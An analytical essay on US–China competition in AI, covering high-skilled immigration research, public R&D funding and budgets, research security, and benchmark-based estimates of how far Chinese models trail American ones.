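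Better evidence of displacement comes from mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and many settled in the United States. They had worked in isolation from the West and were much stronger in some fields than in others. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) used this difference to study the effects of the immigrants' arrival. They compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work with those whose research did not.

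American mathematicians in the overlapping fields published less after 1992 and produced fewer outstanding papers. They also became more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing. The newcomers, who included eminent mathematicians, published enough to roughly make up for the decline, so total US output in mathematics was about what the earlier trend would have predicted.

Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen found a similar pattern among companies in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022). They compared companies that won extra visas in H-1B lotteries with those that lost. Chance decided who won, so the comparison is close to a real experiment. The winners hired fewer other workers, and their patenting did not clearly increase.

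### The case for openness

Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) found large benefits from immigration in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*. In April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and some of the chemists among them moved to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists, because a general boom in chemistry should have increased both.

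Patents by American inventors rose by 31% more in the fields of émigré chemists. The chemists might have moved into fields where they expected to do well, so Moser, Voena and Waldinger ran a second test, predicting which fields would gain émigrés from the pre-1933 research fields of all dismissed chemists, whether or not they later came to America. They again found a large increase in patents. Most of it came from new American inventors entering these fields, rather than from existing ones producing more. A skilled immigrant can therefore raise other people's output, and a count of researchers doesn't measure this effect.

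It is unclear whether AI is more like chemistry in the 1930s or mathematics in the 1990s. Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States in the 1990s competed for a limited number of university posts, while chemists in the 1930s could work for a growing industry. AI companies are also growing fast, which suggests that newcomers displace few people. But researchers at a laboratory compete for its chips, so one more team may mean fewer experiments for the others.

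Both studies are also hard to apply to China, because Jewish chemists could not safely return to Nazi Germany and few Soviet mathematicians had any reason to go back to institutes that could barely pay them. The studies provide some evidence about what immigrants add or displace while they stay, but almost none about the risk that they will go home to a well-funded rival.

Openness also has a practical defence, because companies can respond to visa limits by moving the work abroad. Britta Glennon tested this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). Her two sources of variation were the fall in the H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which hurt companies that relied heavily on the visas most, and the lotteries that the government held when demand exceeded supply.

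Britta Glennon found that American multinationals hired about 0.4 people at their foreign branches for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. Much of the hiring was in Canada, India and China. At the average rate, a hundred rejections would lead to about 40 hires abroad, moving a good part of the work to places where the United States has less control over it.

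Restriction can still be useful despite this effect, because sixty of the hundred jobs do not reappear at the company's foreign branches, and an employee in Vancouver poses fewer risks than one in Beijing. Glennon also studied multinationals, which have foreign offices ready to expand. For small companies, the main harm may be that they never grow. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner (2022) compared start-ups with better and worse luck in the lottery and found that the luckier ones were more likely to raise venture capital and eventually go public. By contrast, Doran, Gelber and Isen found weak effects on patenting, perhaps because they studied different kinds of companies.

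### Driving researchers away

Qian Xuesen's is the most famous case of a country forcing out a scientist. He came from China to study in the United States in 1935, helped found what became NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government accused him of having been a Communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave, officials detained him and then watched him closely for five years, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated.

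The United States let the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen go to China in 1955, while it was negotiating with China for the release of captured American airmen. Dan Kimball, a former Navy Secretary, called his expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the missile programme of China, which launched its first satellite in 1970.

People usually tell Qian's story as an argument for openness, and most of it supports that view, because he had spent 20 years in America and had applied for citizenship. But it also shows how much one returning expert can help a rival, which is what advocates of restriction fear. His influence is easy to exaggerate, though, because China had thousands of other engineers and received substantial Soviet help with missiles until 1960.

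The Justice Department's China Initiative raised similar worries. It began in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but prosecutors soon brought many cases against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or grants. An analysis by MIT Technology Review in December 2021 found that only about a quarter of the cases involved charges of economic espionage or stealing trade secrets, and that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, spent a year under indictment before prosecutors dropped the charges. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said it had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

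Some cases were sound. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about payments from a Chinese university. Failing to disclose such payments can hide conflicts of interest, even when nobody has stolen anything.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States. About 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had received federal grants now avoided applying for them. Worried researchers were probably more likely to respond, and many who had thought about leaving may never do so. A separate analysis from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, with two-thirds of those who left going to China. Because the analysis compares departures before and after the initiative began, the increase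 also includes the effects of the pandemic and of better jobs in China.

A 75% rise in departures is compatible with nearly nine in ten of the leading Chinese AI researchers in America staying there. If 1% of a group used to leave each year, a 75% rise would bring that to 1.75%, and about 90% of the group would still remain after six years.

In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political tension from these other changes by comparing ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States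 also became 2% to 6% less productive. The fall in arrivals was larger than the fall in staying, which fits the pattern among NeurIPS authors.

### When does admitting a rival's researcher pay?

An illustrative calculation can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose a researcher from a rival country applies for a visa. If the host country refuses, the researcher stays home and works for the rival. If the host admits the researcher, he or she stays permanently with probability $r$. In that case the host gains $v$, and the rival loses $w$, the value of the work the researcher would have done there. If the researcher returns home, the rival gains an extra $u$ from skills learned abroad.

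Admission improves the host's relative position if

$$r(v + w) > (1 - r)u$$

which is the same as

$$\frac{u}{v + w} < \frac{r}{1 - r}$$

At $r = 0.87$, the right-hand side is $0.87/0.13$, or about 6.7. Refusal therefore benefits the host only if the rival's extra benefit from one returnee is more than about 6.7 times the host's gain and the rival's loss, combined, from one person who stays.

Suppose $v$ is 10, $w$ is 6 and $u$ is 20. The expected benefit of admission is $0.87 \times 16$, or 13.9, and the expected loss is $0.13 \times 20$, or 2.6, so the host has an expected net gain of 11.3. With these values, admission would leave the host worse off only if $r$ fell below about 56%.

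| Probability of staying ($r$) | Refusal pays if $u$ exceeds this multiple of $(v + w)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.87 | 6.7 |
| 0.79 | 3.8 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 1 |

The formula leaves out theft by someone who is living in the host country. A researcher can pass on secrets and still stay for life, so a high $r$ offers no protection against this. If $t$ is the expected loss from theft, admission pays only if

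$$r(v + w) > (1 - r)u + t$$

In the example, $t$ would have to exceed 11.3 to justify refusal. That could be true at a laboratory whose model weights would be extremely valuable to a rival, but is very unlikely in a university statistics department. Instead of refusing the visa, a government can lower $t$ by limiting what the researcher can see.

It also leaves out effects on other people. $v$ should be higher if immigrants draw new inventors into a field, as the German chemists did, and lower if they push out domestic researchers, as the Soviet mathematicians did. The effect of a refusal also depends on where the researcher goes instead. Someone refused by the United States may go to London rather than stay in Beijing, in which case the rival would lose their work too.

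One returnee can matter far more than the average. If the host admits 100 people and 87 stay, the stayers are worth $87 \times 16$, or 1,392. Of the 13 who return, twelve ordinary ones are worth 240 to the rival. For the whole policy to be a mistake, the remaining returnee would have to be worth more than 1,152 to the rival, about 58 times as much as each of the others. Someone like Qian might come close to that, but immigration officers would have little chance of identifying such a person at 23.

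The biggest uncertainty is probably $r$. The figure of 0.87 describes people who were already at American institutions in 2019, and newer arrivals may be less likely to stay. If the 4% decline that Flynn and colleagues found applied to this group, $r$ would be about 0.835 and the threshold would fall from 6.7 to about 5. A larger decline is plausible, because Chinese companies now pay much better than they did in 2019. The proposed fees on graduates and H-1B workers would also weaken the case for admitting students from China, because they would make staying more expensive without reducing what a returnee takes home.

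## Public research funding as an instrument of competition

Governments also compete through research funding, since foreign doctoral students need financial support as well as visas. It pays for student training, research that companies have little reason to fund, and sometimes computers for universities. The benefits come slowly, and rivals get some of them because they can read the published results.

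According to Agarwal's *America's STEM Talent Pipelines Are Under Strain*, the United States spent about $1.009 trillion on research and development in 2024, or 3.4% of its economy, and most of that money came from business. The case for public funding therefore depends on it doing things that business funding does not.

### What companies leave to governments

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main American funder of university computer science. Professors send it proposals, other researchers review them, and the winners spend much of their grants on doctoral students. The students run the experiments and, over about five years, learn how to do research. Many of those who specialise in AI then join companies. A company could pay for the same training, but the graduates could leave for a competitor as soon as they finished. The government loses nothing when they change employers,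 as long as they stay in the country.

Federal agencies supported about 14% of graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2024, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. The share is low partly because the total includes master's students, who mostly fund their own studies.

Governments can also fund research that may take years to produce results. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from Canadian governments, began funding a small group under Geoffrey Hinton to work on neural networks, which most AI researchers then considered a dead end. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto built a network that won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Few companies would have paid for eight years of unfashionable research on the chance of that result.

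Universities also need chips. A department may have only a few hundred, so academics can study finished models but can rarely test a claim about how to train one. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips. The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which the NSF has run as a pilot since January 2024. It is a shared pool of computing and data, and companies donate some of the computing. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version, far larger than the pilot, would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

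### How the benefits leak

Hinton's group also shows how a country can pay for research that others profit from. Google bought his three-person company in 2013, a few months after the contest, and anyone could use the published method. Canada kept a strong group of researchers in Toronto, but most of the commercial value went to American companies, which had the chips, data and customers to use the idea.

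A published result is worth more to a country that is better able to use it. Let $s$ be what the result would be worth to a country that could use it fully, and $a$ the fraction of this value that a rival can actually get. The rival's gain is

$$g_R = a\,s$$

If $s$ is 10, a country with few AI researchers and hardly any chips might have an $a$ of 0.1 and gain 1 point. China, which employs more NeurIPS authors than the United States, might have an $a$ of 0.8 and gain 8. In 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability "absorptive capacity" and argued that companies do research partly to understand other people's. A rival therefore gains more from the leak as its own abilities improve. American openness weakened the country's position relative to China only slightly in 1990, but does so much more now.

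Even after publicly funded research is published, the country keeps some of the benefit through the know-how of the people who did the work, unless they move abroad. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) identified 13 DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries and spent at least five years in the United States. Most went back, and those who had stayed longer were no more likely to remain. This sample of 13 people at one Chinese company is a poor guide to returnees in general.

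The United States also gains when research findings spread from other countries. It accounts for about a quarter of the world's research spending, according to the National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), so most of the research that could help American companies happens abroad.

### American budgets

The president proposes a budget each year, but only Congress can enact one. The difference has been enormous for the NSF.

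| NSF budget | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, president's request | $3.9 billion | Congress rejected it |
| 2026, as enacted in January 2026 | $8.75 billion | Law |
| 2027, president's request | About $3.9 billion | Proposal |
| 2027, Senate draft | A modest increase on 2026 | Proposal |
| October to 11 December 2026 | Largely 2026 levels | Law, as a stopgap |

Congress cut the 2026 budget by about 3%, whereas the president had asked for a cut of 57%. For 2027, the Senate proposes modest increases for the NSF and for NASA's science programmes, in contrast to the House's plans (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). The bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November is still a draft. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate none (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*,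 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, so they have a reason to prefer another stopgap.

The president's budget requests favor AI over other fields. The 2026 request set aside about $655 million for AI at the NSF and proposed cutting the rest of the agency by about 60%, and NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) again lists AI among its agency-wide investments. This protects AI less than it appears to, because AI also draws on research in other fields. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train frontier models, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn. An official funding only AI in 1980 would probably not have funded psychology.

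The Genesis Mission is the administration's largest effort to use AI in public research. President Trump created it in November 2025 with an executive order that directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train models on them, and use AI agents to run experiments. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the mission depends on the department's existing budget and whatever Congress adds. The department announced more than $320 million for it in December 2025.

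Passing a budget also doesn't guarantee that the money reaches a laboratory. In September 2026 Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million a few days before the authority to spend it ran out, a manoeuvre known as a pocket rescission. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) notes that the largest part was for refugees rather than science, but a president could use the same method on research grants. Congress's auditors consider pocket rescissions illegal, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

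The White House budget office has also proposed a rule that would expand political review of federal grants. The stopgap blocks the rule, but AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) notes that this protection depends on the stopgap, which expires on 11 December. Congress has settled the budget for only a few weeks, so a professor who takes on a student for five years has to guess what will happen to it after that.

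The administration argues for change on the grounds that a lack of money hasn't been the problem. In the White House report *A New Golden Age* (July 2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argues that research spending has grown while scientific productivity has slowed, and that the country relies too heavily on a narrow set of old institutions. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, similarly estimates that keeping up the same rate of progress requires ever more researchers. This slowdown is a reason to reform how agencies award grants, but a weak argument for cutting the grants, because a country that needs more research for each discovery will make fewer discoveries if it does less research.

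### The supply of American scientists

Budget cuts matter most for competition if they shrink the next generation of researchers. *The 2026 US Talent Report*, which Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston published with the Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI in September 2026, assesses how well the United States develops, attracts and retains people in STEM. Zegart and Johnston warn that US advantages over China are narrowing rapidly. They also argue that people are harder to develop, stockpile or replace than other inputs, and that governments measure them less systematically.

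Other figures support the warning about training. Chinese universities produce nearly 50% more doctorates in these subjects each year than American ones, according to The Hechinger Report's *Once globally preeminent, US universities are sliding into decline*, which adds that some American doctoral programmes have stopped taking new applicants. But American universities still award more than two and a half times as many per head of population. Many of these go to foreigners, so the American total depends heavily on attracting and keeping people from abroad.

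The evidence about attracting foreign talent is more mixed. International enrolment in science and engineering at American institutions fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, but FASEB attributes this mainly to a 24% drop in master's students from India. Few master's students go on to build frontier models, so the loss to AI research is probably smaller than 9%, though universities use these students' tuition fees to support other work.

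Federal grants can help most with training, because the NSF can pay for another thousand doctoral places if Congress gives it the money. Grants do much less to retain people after graduation, when private salaries and visas matter more.

### Chinese plans and foreign recruitment grants

China spent about 3.92 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 2.8% of its economy, according to its National Bureau of Statistics. That is roughly $550 billion at market exchange rates, but researchers and equipment cost less in China, so the real gap with the United States is much smaller than exchange rates suggest. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a target of more than 7% growth in spending a year. Growth of exactly 7% would bring spending to about 5.5 trillion yuan by 2030, 40% more than in 2025. This is a national target, not a budget, and companies would have to provide most of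 the money.

China is weak in basic research, the kind of work best suited to public funding. Only about 7% of its research spending goes to basic research, compared with roughly 15% in the United States. It has been able to develop products from basic research that other countries published. If those countries published less, China would have to fund more basic research itself.

Some governments are using grants to recruit scientists directly. ITIF's *America's Competitive Advantage Depends on Retaining Scientific Talent* lists a C$1.7 billion Canadian programme and a €500 million European Commission initiative. The Canadian programme aims to bring in more than 1,000 researchers over about twelve years. Since 2017, India has offered scientists of Indian origin money to set up laboratories, according to AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* (2026).

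Nobody has counted how many people such programmes have drawn from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (2026). One example it gives is Halley Froehlich, who studies how climate change affects seafood and moved from California to Helsinki. Her case may be fairly typical, because these grants are generous for an ecologist but can't match what a frontier laboratory pays. They could still attract the professors who train AI researchers.

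### Private investment and China's missing billions

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 400 times the amount for AI in the NSF's 2026 budget request. California received $218 billion of the private investment, more than three-quarters of the total, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

The much smaller Chinese figure, $12.4 billion, leaves out state guidance funds because it comes from databases of private deals. A guidance fund usually starts with money from a ministry, province or city, adds more from state banks and companies, and then buys shares in businesses the government wants to support. These investments may serve the same purpose as American venture capital, but they don't count as private. In January 2025, for example, China set up a national AI fund with about 60 billion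 yuan (roughly $8 billion). That is about two-thirds of the private total for all of 2025, though the fund will spend it over several years.

Counting China's guidance funds probably wouldn't put it ahead of the United States in AI investment. Even if the funds had spent all of their estimated $912 billion on AI over ten years, they would have added about $91 billion a year. That would bring China's annual total to about $104 billion, and American private investment would still be nearly three times as large. The real ratio must lie between that and the 23 to 1 ratio for private investment alone.

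Both countries' figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own profits, such as Google's spending on DeepMind and Alibaba's on its Qwen models.

### What public research has returned

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens give the best recent estimate of the value of American public research in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). Governments often change research budgets in response to the economy, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the research itself. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore studied the political record behind major changes in five federal agencies' research budgets since the Second World War. They kept only the changes made for other reasons, such as the space race, and tracked business productivity for years afterwards.

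In one study, productivity rose after increases in non-defence government research, but the gains became clear only after about eight years or more. The estimated return was 150% to 300%, meaning that each extra dollar in the country's stock of such research added $1.50 to $3 to output every year. The study attributed about a quarter of post-war growth in business productivity to government research, but found no similar gain from defence research.

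This is a strong argument for public research in general, but a weaker one for using it to compete in AI. Eight years is a long time in a field where a Chinese model can match an American one after five months. The estimate also measures what the United States gained without subtracting what its rivals gained from the same papers. And it averages over medicine, space and other fields, mostly from decades when the government paid for a much larger share of American research. Companies now build nearly all frontier models, so a public grant affects those models mainly when companies later hire the students or use the ideas it supported.

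In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied a case in which the benefits of public research funding were more local. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development paid American companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and other urgent problems, through more than 2,200 contracts worth over half a billion dollars. Gross and Sampat used patents to measure how much of this work took place in each county and field of technology, then compared counties that received a lot of wartime money for a field with counties that received little.

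The heavily funded places and the others had followed similar paths before the war. Afterwards the heavily funded places pulled ahead, and by 1970 they were producing about 50% more patents than they would have otherwise. They also gained more high-technology companies and jobs. Gross and Sampat think that engineers and companies attracted one another, so the clusters kept growing after the contracts ended. Cold War military spending in some of the same fields may also have helped.

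The result suggests that a country can keep a good part of the benefit from research even when the findings spread. But the wartime office was spending when the federal government had funded hardly any university research, and it helped create new clusters. Silicon Valley already has AI companies, engineers and investors, so another public dollar would add little there. The study is more encouraging for a country such as Canada or Britain, or for American regions with good universities and few AI companies. Also, several of America's main industrial rivals were in ruins in 1945, which is not true of China today.

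### Secrecy and research security

American policy since 1985 has been to leave basic research open wherever possible and to classify whatever is too dangerous to publish. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on federally funded research projects, and requires funded researchers to have security training. Applicants must disclose foreign jobs and grants. In 2025 the House proposed denying funding to scientists who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions, but Congress left this out of the final defence bill.

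Supporters of tighter rules can point to gaps in the current ones. In 2024 the House select committee on China identified about 8,800 papers that acknowledged American defence funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 had co-authors with direct links to China's defence research. Stopping such work would limit what people learn by working together, though anyone in China could still read the published results. There is evidence that Chinese researchers' output suffered when collaboration with Americans became riskier, which suggests that such learning matters.

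Secrecy can work, but it also hinders innovation in the country that imposes it. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Gross found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but that companies also moved their patenting away from the affected fields and fewer later inventors built on the hidden work.

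Cutting off a rival's science can hurt both sides. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) studied the split between Allied and German-led science during and after the First World War. Scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side published less afterwards and produced fewer ideas that led to new patents. The United States would probably lose more from such a split today than it would have in 2000, because China now produces a much larger share of high-quality research.

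In the Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) argues that recent limits on access risk weakening the American talent system more than they harm China. His argument relies on what he calls the American "capture effect", the country's ability to attract foreign students and keep many of them during their most productive years. The effect held for decades, but the argument is less persuasive if more of China's best students never leave home. Experts still disagree, and Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* (2026) presents both sides.

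The formula for absolute and relative gains shows what they disagree about. Suppose publishing a result gives the leader 12 points, including the skills of the people who did the work, and gives the rival 8. Keeping it secret gives the leader only 8, because most of its own researchers can't use it, and gives the rival 1. If the government values each point by which its own gain exceeds the rival's at $k$, the two choices are worth

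$$V_{\text{open}} = 12 + 4k \qquad V_{\text{secret}} = 8 + 7k$$

Secrecy is better only if $k$ is above about 1.3. If the rival would soon make the same discovery and gain 5 points anyway, secrecy is worth $8 + 3k$, which is less than the value of openness for any $k$ of zero or more. A government should therefore keep a result secret only if the rival is unlikely to find it alone and few people at home need it. Details of how to make a weapon could meet both conditions, but a general improvement in how neural networks learn would usually meet neither.

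In 2024, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended that agencies assess risks case by case rather than by broad category, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *U.S. Needs New Strategy to Recruit and Retain STEM Talent*. This takes more expertise than a blanket ban. It also relies on the judgment of officials, who will get more blame for approving a project that later helps the Chinese military than for turning away a useful researcher.

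In AI, these rules also don't cover much of what a rival would most like to learn. They apply mainly to people who take federal money, while companies that don't need that money hold the most valuable training methods. Those companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so tighter rules on university grants would slow open American research and do little to protect the frontier models.

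## How large the American lead is and how followers close it

In the second half of 2026, estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. They came from tests of different models on different kinds of work, and some measured the gap in points rather than months. A lag in months is how long ago the best American model was about as good as the best Chinese model is now.

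### What user votes measure

Stanford's finding that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 comes from Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with the results of games. If one model's rating is $d$ points above another's, voters should prefer it with probability

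$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Lynch gives the percentage but not the ratings. The best models were rated about 1,500 at the time, so a 2.7% lead would be roughly 39 points. Setting $d$ to 39 gives a probability of about 0.56, which means that, leaving ties aside, voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 pairings, compared with 50 if the two were equally good.

The percentage means very little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, people would vote exactly as before, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, which doesn't imply that Chinese models can do 97% of what American ones can.

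Votes are a good guide to which chatbot people like, but not to which is better at hard technical work, because a voter who can't check a proof may choose whichever one reads better. And when both models answer an easy question correctly, the vote is weak evidence of which is more capable.

### Treating benchmarks like exams

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from school exams, where correctly answering a hard question is better evidence of ability than correctly answering an easy one. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability score that best explains each model's results.

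Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It measures the lag on each day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding the last day when the best American model scored no higher, counting a difference of up to one point as a tie. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4, so the average partly reflects a gap that has since narrowed.

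The American government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. CAISI models the chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ as

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. It then rescales ability so that every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. A 39-point lead on Arena multiplies the odds of winning a vote by only 1.25.

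The size of the gap depends heavily on the test:

| CAISI test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not published (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages, not published (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
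| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models are near the maximum in mathematics, so that test could hardly show a gap. Developers can also train for tests they have seen. According to the Interconnects newsletter essay *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind, and a good score directly affects a listed Chinese company's share price. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance.

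The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's results show a widening gap, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. But CAISI's next results were more favorable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June, was about as good overall as an American model from six months earlier. In cyber tasks it matched one from just over four months earlier.

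Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. Neither government has an obvious reason to exaggerate how quickly China is closing the gap in hacking.

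### Converting points into months

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a lag of seven months is worth

$$14 \times \frac{7}{12} \approx 8.2 \text{ points}$$

Yet Epoch AI also found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by eight points but by only four months. An eight-point gap should correspond to a lag of almost seven months.

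Most of the difference comes from a generous rule about what counts as catching up. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a different random sample of the results. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if it is probably weaker. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate increases the lag from four months to six. The eight-point gap is simply the difference between best estimates.

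Progress also comes in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The best American score had stayed close to 150 from August 2025 until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, almost eight points above Kimi K2.6, which would be more than six months of progress at the average rate.

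A month's lead also represents a larger gap in ability than it used to. Models that answer without first reasoning at length improved by only six points a year, and at that rate a seven-month lead would equal 3.5 points. A follower can therefore cut its lag in months and still be further behind in ability.

### Kimi K3 and the months since

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in Arena's votes on front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

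Kimi K3's relative performance varied widely between tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 led Fable 5 by 48 points in the coding votes, enough to win about 57% of pairings. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics test, while some American models solved close to 90%.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI institutes, found that Kimi K3 was also well behind in hacking. The institutes asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The most capable American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American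 models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the simulated network, like some real ones, had no defenders.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used the first benchmark results to estimate Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index, and put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. The same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. Tests of AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. In *On Kimi K3*, another blogger, thezvi, guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four. About five months is probably the best estimate for July, with a smaller gap in everyday coding and a larger one in mathematics and hacking.

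The measured lag falls when a good Chinese model comes out, then grows every day until the next one. Without a better Chinese model, Kimi K3's lag of about five months would have grown to more than nine by late November. Headlines written the day after a release therefore report the gap at its smallest. Kimi K3 fell from third place on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

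Chinese models have improved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index in August, three points behind Claude Opus 5. But by 27 November, Ahmed (2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) thought Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. He reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which aren't comparable with August's because Artificial Analysis revised its index in September.

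Chinese models have trailed American ones in tests throughout the past year. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up partly because they mistake its ambitions and resources for achievements.

### How followers catch up

A follower can learn a good deal by reading what other developers publish. GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026, uses a method from DeepSeek that reduces computation by processing only the most relevant parts of a long text, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. American companies now publish much less, so Chinese developers probably learn more from one another's publications than from OpenAI's.

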